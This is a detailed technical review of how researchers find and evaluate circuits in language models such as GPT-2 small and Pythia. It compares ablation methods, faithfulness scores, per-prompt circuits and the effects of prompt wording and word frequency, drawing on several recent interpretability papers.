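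Their third case shows most clearly how resampling differs from averaging. Nanda and colleagues described a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component is averaged out, the model picks the right sport about 33% of the time, as it would by guessing. When every component is resampled, it gets 0%, because each corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport and the model answers for that athlete instead. The circuit also scores 0% when the rest of the model is resampled. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes Nanda and colleagues, who were trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not the full circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroys the model's performance with either method.

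### Dividing by a small difference

When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit on each prompt separately, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average, because very high and very low scores can cancel out.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. The score divides by the model's effect, so it can become extremely large on prompts where that effect is close to zero. The table shows two prompts on which a circuit exceeds the model's logit difference by 1.

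| Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 125% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 2,100% |

Some differences in IOI are bound to be close to zero, because GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher on 0.7% of prompts and so must score the two names almost equally on some others.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on circuits they had found with a refinement of EAP-IG. They first checked whether the outliers arise because one circuit has to serve many prompts. For subject-verb agreement, they found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, but the scores still varied enormously. On the worst prompt, the circuit's error was about 20 times the model's effect, the same ratio as in the second row of the table. A circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.27 times the effect on that prompt, while some larger circuits had errors of about 80 times the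 effect. Wu and colleagues think a small circuit can match the model on a single prompt by coincidence, and that adding edges can worsen that match while improving the circuit overall. They therefore assign each circuit the worst error found at its size or any larger size.

Prompts with a small model effect tended to have the largest relative errors but the smallest absolute ones, as one would expect if dividing by the model effect inflates the relative error. Wu and colleagues found broadly the same trends for IOI and greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But many of the individual correlations were not significant, and for greater-than they left out the prompts with the largest effects, because on that task the absolute error first rises with the effect and then falls.

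Arithmetic only partly explains why the relative error is large when the effect is small. The relative error would stay constant if the absolute error shrank in proportion to the effect, so Wu and colleagues also had to explain why the absolute error shrinks more slowly. Their scores measure how much each edge contributes to the model's effect. On prompts with a larger effect, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. The minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total on prompts with a small effect, so a circuit of fixed size misses a larger fraction of the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues consider this unimportant because there is so little behaviour to miss on these prompts.

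The same issue decides how to average over prompts. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. When a reviewer raised the discrepancy, they replied that the two are equivalent because averaging is linear, but division is not. For the two prompts in the table, averaging the percentages gives 1,112.5%, while dividing the averages gives 149%. The second figure is a weighted average of the first kind:

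Σ F_i / Σ M_i = Σ (M_i / Σ M_j) · (F_i / M_i)

where F_i and M_i are the circuit's and the model's logit differences on prompt i. The prompt where the model's difference is 0.05 gets only about 1% of the weight.

Wu and colleagues prefer to divide the averages for this reason, and because search algorithms add edge scores over prompts in a similar way. This seems right on IOI if the aim is to summarise how much of the model's total preference the circuit reproduces. It would be a poor choice on a task where the model's effects were often negative, since these could cancel the positive ones and make the denominator tiny.

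Neither method detects errors that cancel across prompts. If the model's logit difference is 4 on two prompts, and the circuit's is 0 on one and 8 on the other, both methods give 100%. Averaging the absolute errors and then dividing by the model's average logit difference would prevent this cancellation. It would also keep a few prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero from dominating the result.

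The reply also doesn't address other evidence. Rare near-zero denominators can explain the outliers, but they don't so easily explain a 50-point spread across the middle half of the prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* also reports serious mismatches, using a measure without that denominator. De Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's under resampling, and searched for the inputs where it was largest. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Some of this mismatch may concern words other than the two names, and Wang and colleagues never tried to explain the model's predictions for those words.

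### A compiled model with a known program

Nobody knows the right circuit for IOI independently of these tests, so it is hard to say which score to believe. Miller and colleagues therefore used a model whose algorithm they could read. Tracr is a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, without training. Conmy and colleagues had tested their search algorithm, ACDC, on two Tracr models, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

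For the input y, x, z, x, w, the second model outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. It has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head.

1. The MLP marks each character as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it is not, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. At each position, the head averages the marks from the start of the sequence up to that position. At the fourth position it averages 0, 1, 0 and 1 to get 1/2.

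The head gets the marks from the MLP. To select which marks to average, it also needs each character's position in the sequence, which it gets directly from the input. The edge from the input to the head also carries the characters themselves, but the head uses only the positions.

A researcher ablating just this edge could resample it by running the model on z, w, w, y, x and giving the head the input from that sequence.

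| Edge from the input to the head | Character it carries at the fourth position | Position it carries | Head's output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | x | fourth | 1/2 |
| Resampled | y | fourth | 1/2 |
| Set to zero | none | none | no longer reliable |

Resampling the edge from the input changes the character, which the head does not use, but keeps the position. The head still averages the first four marks, which reach it from the MLP through another edge, so its output stays the same. Setting the edge from the input to zero also removes the position, which the head needs to select the right marks. If it averaged all five, for example, it would output 2/5 everywhere. The circuit therefore needs this edge when tested with zeros but not when tested by resampling.

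Conmy and colleagues used the edges required under zero ablation as the reference circuit. This explains why ACDC recovered it perfectly when they ran the search with zeros but did badly when they used corrupted activations. ACDC removed an edge that made no difference under resampling, and they counted this as a mistake.

Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit as the edges required under resampling. ACDC then recovered it perfectly, as did Subnetwork Probing and HISP, the two algorithms that Conmy and colleagues had compared with ACDC. The same happened for the model that reverses a sequence. Miller and colleagues had also changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges directly. The original versions scored whole components and included every edge between two important ones. In the "x" model, the input and the second-layer head are both important, so the original versions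 would include the edge between them whether or not it matters.

ACDC already worked with edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the mismatched ablations were the problem. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of how good the algorithms are. The reference now consists of the edges that matter under resampling, and the algorithm tests edges by resampling them, so both apply the same criterion. The model also has so few working parts that little else can go wrong. When an algorithm fails to recover a published circuit, the reason may only be that the people who found the circuit used a different ablation.

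### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task" and that a set of prompts has no optimal circuit until someone specifies an ablation and a metric. The compiled model is good evidence for the second claim because the same weights and prompts yield two circuits, neither of which rests on a mistake. Which one counts as the right answer depends on whether the researcher treats finding each character's position as part of the task.

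Miller and colleagues found out what the edge carries by reading the program, so their description is true whichever ablation is used. The two tests differ in whether the circuit has to supply the position or is given it. On Cummins's definition, an analysis of how the model calculates a running proportion would have to mention position, so the edge has the function of supplying it. An analysis of how the output depends on which characters are "x", with the positions fixed, could leave out that function.

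The choice between zeros and resampling matters only because of what information the replacement preserves, which a researcher can't tell from the method's name alone. If a researcher resampled the edge using an input from a different position, the head would average the wrong marks. If they replaced the edge with an average instead, a separate average for each position would preserve the position, but a single average over all positions would not.

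Miller and colleagues made a similar slip. They advise ablating with zeros to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next in the IOI circuit, and with averages to take that mechanism for granted. A reader of their blog post pointed out that averages over web text should work just as well as zeros for the first purpose, since only averages over IOI-like sentences preserve the information that a name is due, and Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. Another commenter argued that a clear enough question has one correct kind of ablation, and they replied that this was what they had meant. On that reading, one can tell from the ablation which question a researcher has actually asked.

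The conclusion also applies to only some of the IOI results. Using four ABC sentences instead of a hundred gives a noisier estimate of the same average, but the model's task stays the same. The order of averaging changes how a researcher summarises results over prompts, and ablating edges instead of heads tests a different hypothesis about which connections belong to the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* shows that all of these choices affect the score, but better practice could remove some of the disagreement without a choice between tasks.

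*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* separates the task from the test more cleanly. It defines a task by its prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success, and then evaluates each circuit together with a stated ablation. A reader can then see whether two scores differ because of the task or the test. However, the task definition no longer specifies what the circuit has to supply, so a claim that a circuit performs the task is incomplete without the ablation.

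### Optimal ablation

If different replacement values give different answers, it is natural to look for the best one. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) first ask how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. Replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that later components need, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component was contributing. The athletes example shows both kinds of damage, since averaging every component left the model guessing among three sports, while resampling made it answer for the wrong athlete.

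Their method replaces the component's activation with one constant, chosen to do as little damage as possible:

a* = argmin_a E_x [ L(M(x | A = a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x | A = a) is its output with component A fixed at the value a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson used KL divergence as L for circuits. The value a is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt.

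The best constant can be far from the average. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, and later components fail on anything in between. Replacing its output with the average, 5, then causes failures on every prompt, while a constant 0 or 10 is wrong on only half of them. No formula gives the best value in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

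They prove that no replacement independent of the prompt does less damage on average than the optimal constant, a*. A random replacement is a mix of constants, each of which does at least as much damage on average as a*, so the mix does too. Zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation all use replacements that are independent of the prompt. Any damage they do beyond that of a* must come from spoofing, because a* gives the model no more information than they do.

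Li and Janson compared six ways to replace the activation of each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI. The reference in the last column is the activation from the same sentence with three different names. This sentence keeps the template and most of the words, so the reference still depends on the prompt. Li and Janson consider this replacement the best of the earlier methods when such a sentence is available.

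| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with the three-name replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over IOI sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random IOI sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over three-name sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Same sentence with three different names | 88.9% | 1 |

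For a typical component, about two thirds of the effect of averaging and nearly nine tenths of the effect of zeroing are avoidable damage. The correlation for zeros is low, so the choice of replacement also changes which components look most important, not just how important they look.

For whole circuits, ACDC and EAP can't use optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit and would have to be found again for every candidate. Li and Janson instead used uniform gradient sampling, which learns the circuit and the constants together. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 88% less divergence from the model than the best under resampling, 62% less than under averaging, and 32% less than under replacement from three-name sentences. Optimal ablation provably beats resampling and averaging if the search works well. The comparison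 with three-name sentences is more informative, because that replacement could have carried useful information about the prompt and still did worse.

The choice of ablation also changes how circuits that researchers found by hand compare with those found by search. Under the other ablations, a search could find circuits with fewer edges than the published ones and 70–85% less divergence from the model. Under optimal ablation, circuits of the same size improved on the published ones by only 29% for IOI and 42% for greater-than. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because careful manual work arguably identified the important components. That argument assumes the published circuits are good. The improvement might also be smaller because well-chosen constants make up for some of what a circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between better and worse circuits.

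Li and Janson also used the method in place of Gaussian noise to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant and restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. Restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure for any group under noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15–23, the average was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. The gap between the important layers and the others is wider than under noise, which suggests that some of the small effects measured under noise came from the noise itself.

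Optimal constants did less well in a later benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, where searching with corrupted prompts gave better circuits than searching with averages or optimal constants, which scored about the same. But the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to evaluate circuits, so methods that search with them benefit from a matching ablation, as in the compiled model. For this comparison, Mueller and colleagues used the optimal constants with EAP, not with the joint search that Li and Janson recommend.

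Optimal ablation removes the arbitrary choice of a replacement value, but the researcher first has to choose a metric and decide how widely to share each constant. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's, but someone more interested in performance could compare them with the correct answers instead. In the model that counts "x", a single constant for all positions would erase the position information and make the edge from the input necessary, while a separate constant for each position would preserve that information and make the edge dispensable.

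The constant also depends on the prompts used to fit it. If a head favours all names equally, a constant fitted to IOI sentences can reproduce its effect, as can an average over ABC sentences, so the head will appear to contribute nothing. With a constant fitted to web text, where the next word is usually not a name, ablating the head would make the right answer less likely.

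## Keeping the task and changing the prompts

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using sentences built from 15 templates. Most people would say the task stays the same if a sentence starts with "After" instead of "When", or if its words are less common. Researchers have found that either change can lead a search to a different circuit, but a different circuit doesn't always mean that the model computes the answer differently.

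### A separate circuit for each prompt

Researchers usually average edge scores over prompts from several templates, which gives one circuit for the whole task. Méloux and colleagues had observed that paraphrasing a prompt can change the circuit greatly. To learn why, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt.

They used CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG. Where EAP-IG multiplies its average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation, CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change during one step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

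score = Σ_k (∂M/∂a)_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here M is the metric, a is one number in the edge's activation, and k counts the steps. EAP-IG overrates an edge if its activation changes mostly while the metric is insensitive to it, because EAP-IG multiplies the full change by gradients from steps where the activation hardly moved. CEAP avoids this error. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on fresh samples of prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, so differences between templates are less likely to be sampling noise.

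Wu and colleagues' main example is subject-verb agreement. After "The book on the table", a model should prefer singular verbs, and the corrupted prompt is "The books on the table". The task has 15 sentence types, each with a singular and a plural version. They took 1,000 prompts, found a circuit for each, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

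The position of the noun that decides the verb may explain why the two groups use different edges. In six of the 15 sentence types, this noun is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent" (which could continue "likes"). In the other nine, more words follow it, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and". When the noun comes last, its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. Otherwise, attention heads have to bring it there from an earlier position. If the two groups divide this way, their different edges are not surprising, because one rule of grammar covers two problems that are quite different for a transformer.

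The results for IOI and greater-than are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also use different circuits for different templates on these tasks. For most comparisons, they chose a circuit size at which the average error was below 20% of the model's effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, did not meet that standard, so the circuits they compared there were not very faithful.

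The greater-than prompts all used one sentence frame, as in "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13", and the templates were labelled by the tens digit of the year. Most people would not call a change of digit a rephrasing. The circuits for the digits 1 to 9 also changed gradually from one digit to the next instead of forming separate clusters.

Wu and colleagues give an example of applying a circuit from one template to another. The score is the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong number.

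| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 0.13. On "The teachers the parent", the circuit from the other prompt makes the model favor a verb of the wrong number, giving a negative score. Wu and colleagues describe this as pushing the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. A simpler explanation may be that the circuit lacks the relevant edges. Every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which takes a plural verb, so if the relevant edges were missing, these activations alone would make the score negative. The circuit from "The teachers the parent" worked fairly well on the other prompt, so two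 circuits that share few edges can still perform some of the same functions.

### Sparse models

Wu and colleagues conclude that if each template has its own circuit, it may be impossible to find a circuit for the whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. A researcher who adjusts a circuit to steer the model's behaviour then can't be sure how the model will respond to an untested template. Wu and colleagues also see the use of separate circuits as a shortcoming of current models. A person can solve every IOI sentence with one procedure, so a model that uses several is storing redundant algorithms when a more compact one would do.

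One possible remedy is to train models with most of their weights fixed at zero. Gao and colleagues had shown that this makes circuits smaller, possibly because a sparse model has to merge its circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on Gao and colleagues' models with two Python tasks: closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, and distinguishing what follows "else" from what follows "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the model's edges.

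| Model | Quotation marks | else and elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Overlap between templates rises as the sparse models get sparser. But overlap between circuits for the two tasks rises too, by about as much as overlap between templates for quotation marks. This may be because the sparsest models have fewer parts, so each part serves more purposes. The sparse model closest to the dense one in test loss has 3.7 million nonzero weights, and it has no more overlap than the dense model on either task.

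These figures are low but well above the overlap of about 0.03 expected between two random circuits of this size. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.31 share nearly half their edges. The sparse models' circuits therefore depend much less on the template than GPT-2 small's do on subject-verb agreement, where the two groups have almost nothing in common.

### Defining a task by its circuit

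Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as "the collection of samples that engage the same circuit". The model's processing would then determine which prompts belong together, rather than people's judgment.

Researchers could group prompts by their circuits without circular reasoning, even though they usually define a circuit as the part of a model that performs a task. CEAP can find a circuit for a single prompt before anyone has decided which other prompts belong with it, so researchers could find all the circuits first and group the prompts afterwards.

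But CEAP also needs the researcher to supply a corrupted version of the prompt and say which answers to compare. For "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", one choice is to replace the second "John" with a third name and compare "Mary" with "John". Another is to replace the sentence with one that calls for a place and compare all names with all places. These choices would probably give different circuits for the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the circuit. As on Cummins's account, the researcher has to choose a capacity to explain before the model's processing can determine which components count as functional.

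The definition also needs a rule for when two circuits count as the same, which is difficult to set. For example, if the greater-than circuits for neighbouring digits are similar but those for distant digits are not, any boundary between tasks will be arbitrary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no principled way to tell which templates use the same circuit.

Even with such a rule, the definition would make some useful claims trivial. "The model performs this task with one circuit" would be true by definition. A circuit could also never fail to generalise to new prompts within its task, because prompts that used another circuit would belong to another task. The finding that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for subject-verb agreement only makes sense if subject-verb agreement is one task in the ordinary sense. It seems better to keep the ordinary sense of "task" and give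 prompts that share a circuit another name, such as "prompt family".

### Families of IOI prompts

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, each template has its own corrupted version, so differences between circuits could partly reflect differences in the corruption. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found template-dependent circuits using ACC++, a method that uses no corrupted prompts. ACC++ explains why each attention head attends to the token it does.

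1. It starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the chosen answer.
2. For each attention head among them, it splits the head's input into the contributions of earlier components. It then splits each contribution into the directions that the head uses to match queries with keys.
3. It ranks these pieces by how much they increase the head's attention to the token in question, and removes them from the top of the list until the attention falls below a threshold.
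4. The removed pieces, which Franco and colleagues call signals, become the edges of the circuit. The method then repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits for individual prompts form clear clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depend strongly on the order of the names, which fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that the published circuit scores differently on the two orders. In Pythia-160M, smaller changes of wording matter more. Researchers would therefore have to group the same prompts differently for each model.

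Heads also receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues take as evidence of distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. When they translated IOI into other languages, the model reused many of the same components, but the signals between them often depended on the language. In a comparison of four languages, the differences between circuits were consistent with how closely the languages are related.

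A circuit drawn only as a set of heads would miss these differences. It is less certain that the signals amount to different mechanisms, partly because many are hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether a judge matched that description to text that strongly activates the signal more often than to random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also selects signals for their effect on attention, and a signal can redirect a head's attention without changing the answer much, although ablating the signals often changed performance on IOI.

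### Sentences on which the IOI circuit should fail

The usual summary of the IOI circuit is a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried sentences on which this procedure gives no answer. One version inserts "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so that both names occur twice. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times and "John" only twice. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared GPT-2 small with the published circuit, replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages.

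| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model still prefers "Mary" on the altered sentences, but less strongly. The circuit does much better than the model, even though it should fail if it works as described.

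Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit specifies the token positions at which each head operates. Its duplicate-token and induction heads operate only at the second "John", so averaging out everything else removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to the second "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" instead of "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the second occurrence of the subject.

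The researchers had therefore built part of the answer into the circuit by specifying which repeated name it should examine. This does no harm on the original sentences, because only one name is repeated. The high scores on the new sentences come from how the test was set up, so they are not evidence that the model itself would solve those sentences the same way.

New searches on the altered sentences give better evidence that the model reuses the circuit. Nainani and colleagues report that the new circuits contain every head in the original. The overlap in edges is 92% when "Mary" occurs twice and 85% when she occurs three times, and the extra edges come from the extra tokens.

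This seems to conflict with the template clusters, perhaps because the studies compare circuits in different ways. Nainani and colleagues compare a small circuit with its extensions, while Wu and colleagues compare circuits with thousands of edges, many of which may contribute little. Heads can also stay in a circuit while the signals between them change. Researchers who agree on all the measurements could therefore still disagree about whether GPT-2 small uses "the same circuit" for two IOI sentences.

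### Rare words and common words

Changing the template often changes the positions of the relevant words, and this alone could force the model to use different connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt format fixed and varied only how common the words were.

The task is to copy a word. Each prompt has five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones. Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, with 703 lowercase words per band, matched for length. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands according to these frequencies.

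For each condition they drew three sets of words and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. At first sight the results suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.37. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger.

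The table gives the average overlap between circuits from different draws of the same band, and between circuits from different bands. The last two columns show how much accuracy improves after adding further edges from one band's circuit to a core of edges found in all five conditions. The first of these columns gives the improvement on that band, and the second gives the improvement on the other bands.

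| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Word frequency has a statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is far smaller than the variation between samples from the same frequency band. Most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words would therefore also appear between two searches on equally common words. Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look adapted to different inputs but perform the same function.

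Makou and colleagues mainly use transfer efficiency to measure whether the extra edges are specialised. This is the average gain on other bands divided by the gain on the edges' own band, and it ranges from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. The evidence is weaker than it looks. They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the gain is 0.76, which is the difference between the core's accuracy of 0.12 and the full circuit's 0.88. Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing once the more widely shared edges are present. The added edges therefore probably include everything outside the core, and many of them belong to the circuits of several bands, so it is not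 surprising that they help on several bands.

A different comparison supports their conclusion more directly. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition can't perform the task alone, and only about 1% of them appear in all three draws. If the models had a special mechanism for rare words, its edges should appear more consistently across draws.

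Makou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on subject-verb agreement, using the same sentence frame with nouns from different frequency bands. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Wu and colleagues had found almost no overlap between the circuits for different groups of templates in GPT-2 small. The two teams used different models and search methods, but their results suggest that changing the structure of a sentence affects the circuit much more than changing how common its words are.

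### Keeping connections that the search deleted

The shared core appears to perform far better when the test disables fewer connections. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, including connections that the search removed.

The core of edges found in all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test, which lets it use other connections, and 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test, which limits it to its own. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B. A core can therefore look nearly perfect in the source-level test even if it almost always fails without the other connections.

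Makou and colleagues argue that source-level tests can hide the fact that several sets of edges do the same job, because each set comes with so many extra connections that they all seem to succeed. The IOI circuit had looked closer to the full model for a similar reason when Wang and colleagues ablated heads instead of edges.

### Telling a different circuit from a different computation

Researchers should first repeat the search without changing the condition. In the copying experiment, this showed that most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. The same comparison strengthens the result for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where circuits for different prompts overlapped substantially only when the prompts came from the same group of templates. Noise in the search would have reduced the overlap within groups too.

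A second test is to run the model under one condition with only the edges of the circuit found under another. If the model still does the task, it doesn't need the edges that distinguish the two circuits. Makou and colleagues also tried this with a change in format, removing the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts. In Pythia-160M, the circuit from the standard prompts was 92.4% accurate on those prompts and 88.9% accurate on the shorter ones. The overlap between the circuits for the two formats was only 0.54, so changing the format can also change the circuit without changing how the model solves the task.

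Makou and colleagues checked that their test could fail, since a test that always found successful transfer would be worthless. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token of the prompt is a cue for which rule to follow. One rule is to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, and the other is to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

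Before searching for circuits, the researchers ablated groups of components to test whether the rules depended on different components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs after the first layer did the reverse. This is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than comparing edges, because each ablation impaired one ability without impairing the other.

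ACDC's circuits for the two rules then had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. A circuit for one rule did little better than guessing on the other, and adding its specific edges did not help. The transfer test can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, but it might miss a slight one, or fail to distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their parts in a model trained on ordinary text.

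There may be a slight difference in the copying task. Under resampling, circuits did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling, because it disappeared when they used zeros and was not significant when they used averages. Neither result is strong evidence for that explanation. With zeros, the models above 160 million parameters were close to chance, which leaves almost no performance to compare. With averages, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at about 5 to 7 percentage points, but less certain.

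The transfer test could also miss small advantages. The smallest advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so the circuits for two bands would look identical if they used the same edges at different positions. Makou and colleagues found a very small but statistically significant difference of this kind. They did not look for differences among features inside a component, so a head could still carry different signals for rare and common words, as some heads seem to do for different IOI templates.

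Interchange tests examine what the model's activations contain and don't depend on a circuit. Makou and colleagues ran a model on a prompt of rare words, replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt of common words, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of frequency bands. The average differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between replacements from the same band and replacements from a different one.

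They describe this as causal evidence that the bands' representations are interchangeable, which is true at the layers they compared. But they used the layer where the swap worked best, which was always late in the network (the last of 12 in Pythia-160M). The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, so two quite different methods of finding a word would pass the test if both ended by writing the answer in the same format. A swap in the middle of the process would be more informative, because later components would have to continue from an intermediate result taken from another run.

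In all five models, the prediction settles on its final value later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%). This delay also appears in the full models, so the search for circuits doesn't cause it. Makou and colleagues could not explain it. The same heads may take longer to produce a clear answer, or later layers may do additional work for rare words.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues had already swapped an intermediate signal. They gave the name movers a position signal from a sentence with the other name order, and the model preferred the wrong name. This suggests that the name movers read the signal in the same way for both name orders, although Franco and colleagues found different circuits for the two orders. Earlier heads may produce the signal differently in each order, or the signal may simply take a different value. Finding out which would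 require similar swaps further upstream, between the duplicate-token or induction heads and the S-inhibition heads that read from them.

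## Varying many analysis choices at once

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, such as the metric, the ablation or the wording of the prompts. Anyone searching for a circuit has to choose all of these, along with smaller choices such as how to combine edge scores across prompts and how many edges to keep. Two studies varied many of these choices and report that the resulting circuits differ greatly. Some of that variation, but not all of it, comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes.

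### Edge scores from prompt to prompt

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) treats a circuit search as a statistical estimator. The search takes a sample of prompts and returns a circuit, so it makes sense to ask how much the circuit would change with another sample.

They first ablated edges in GPT-2 small one at a time and recorded the exact effect on each prompt, for both IOI and greater-than. Because a large effect naturally varies more than a small one, they divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect across prompts by the size of its mean effect. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is high for many edges, so an edge that matters on one prompt may matter much less on another.

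Edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast gradient-based approximation, increases the relative variation. Its scores have a smaller mean and a smaller spread than the exact effects, but the mean shrinks more. For example, if an edge's true effects on two prompts are 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5. If EAP estimates these effects as 0.2 and 1.0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the ratio rises to 0.67.

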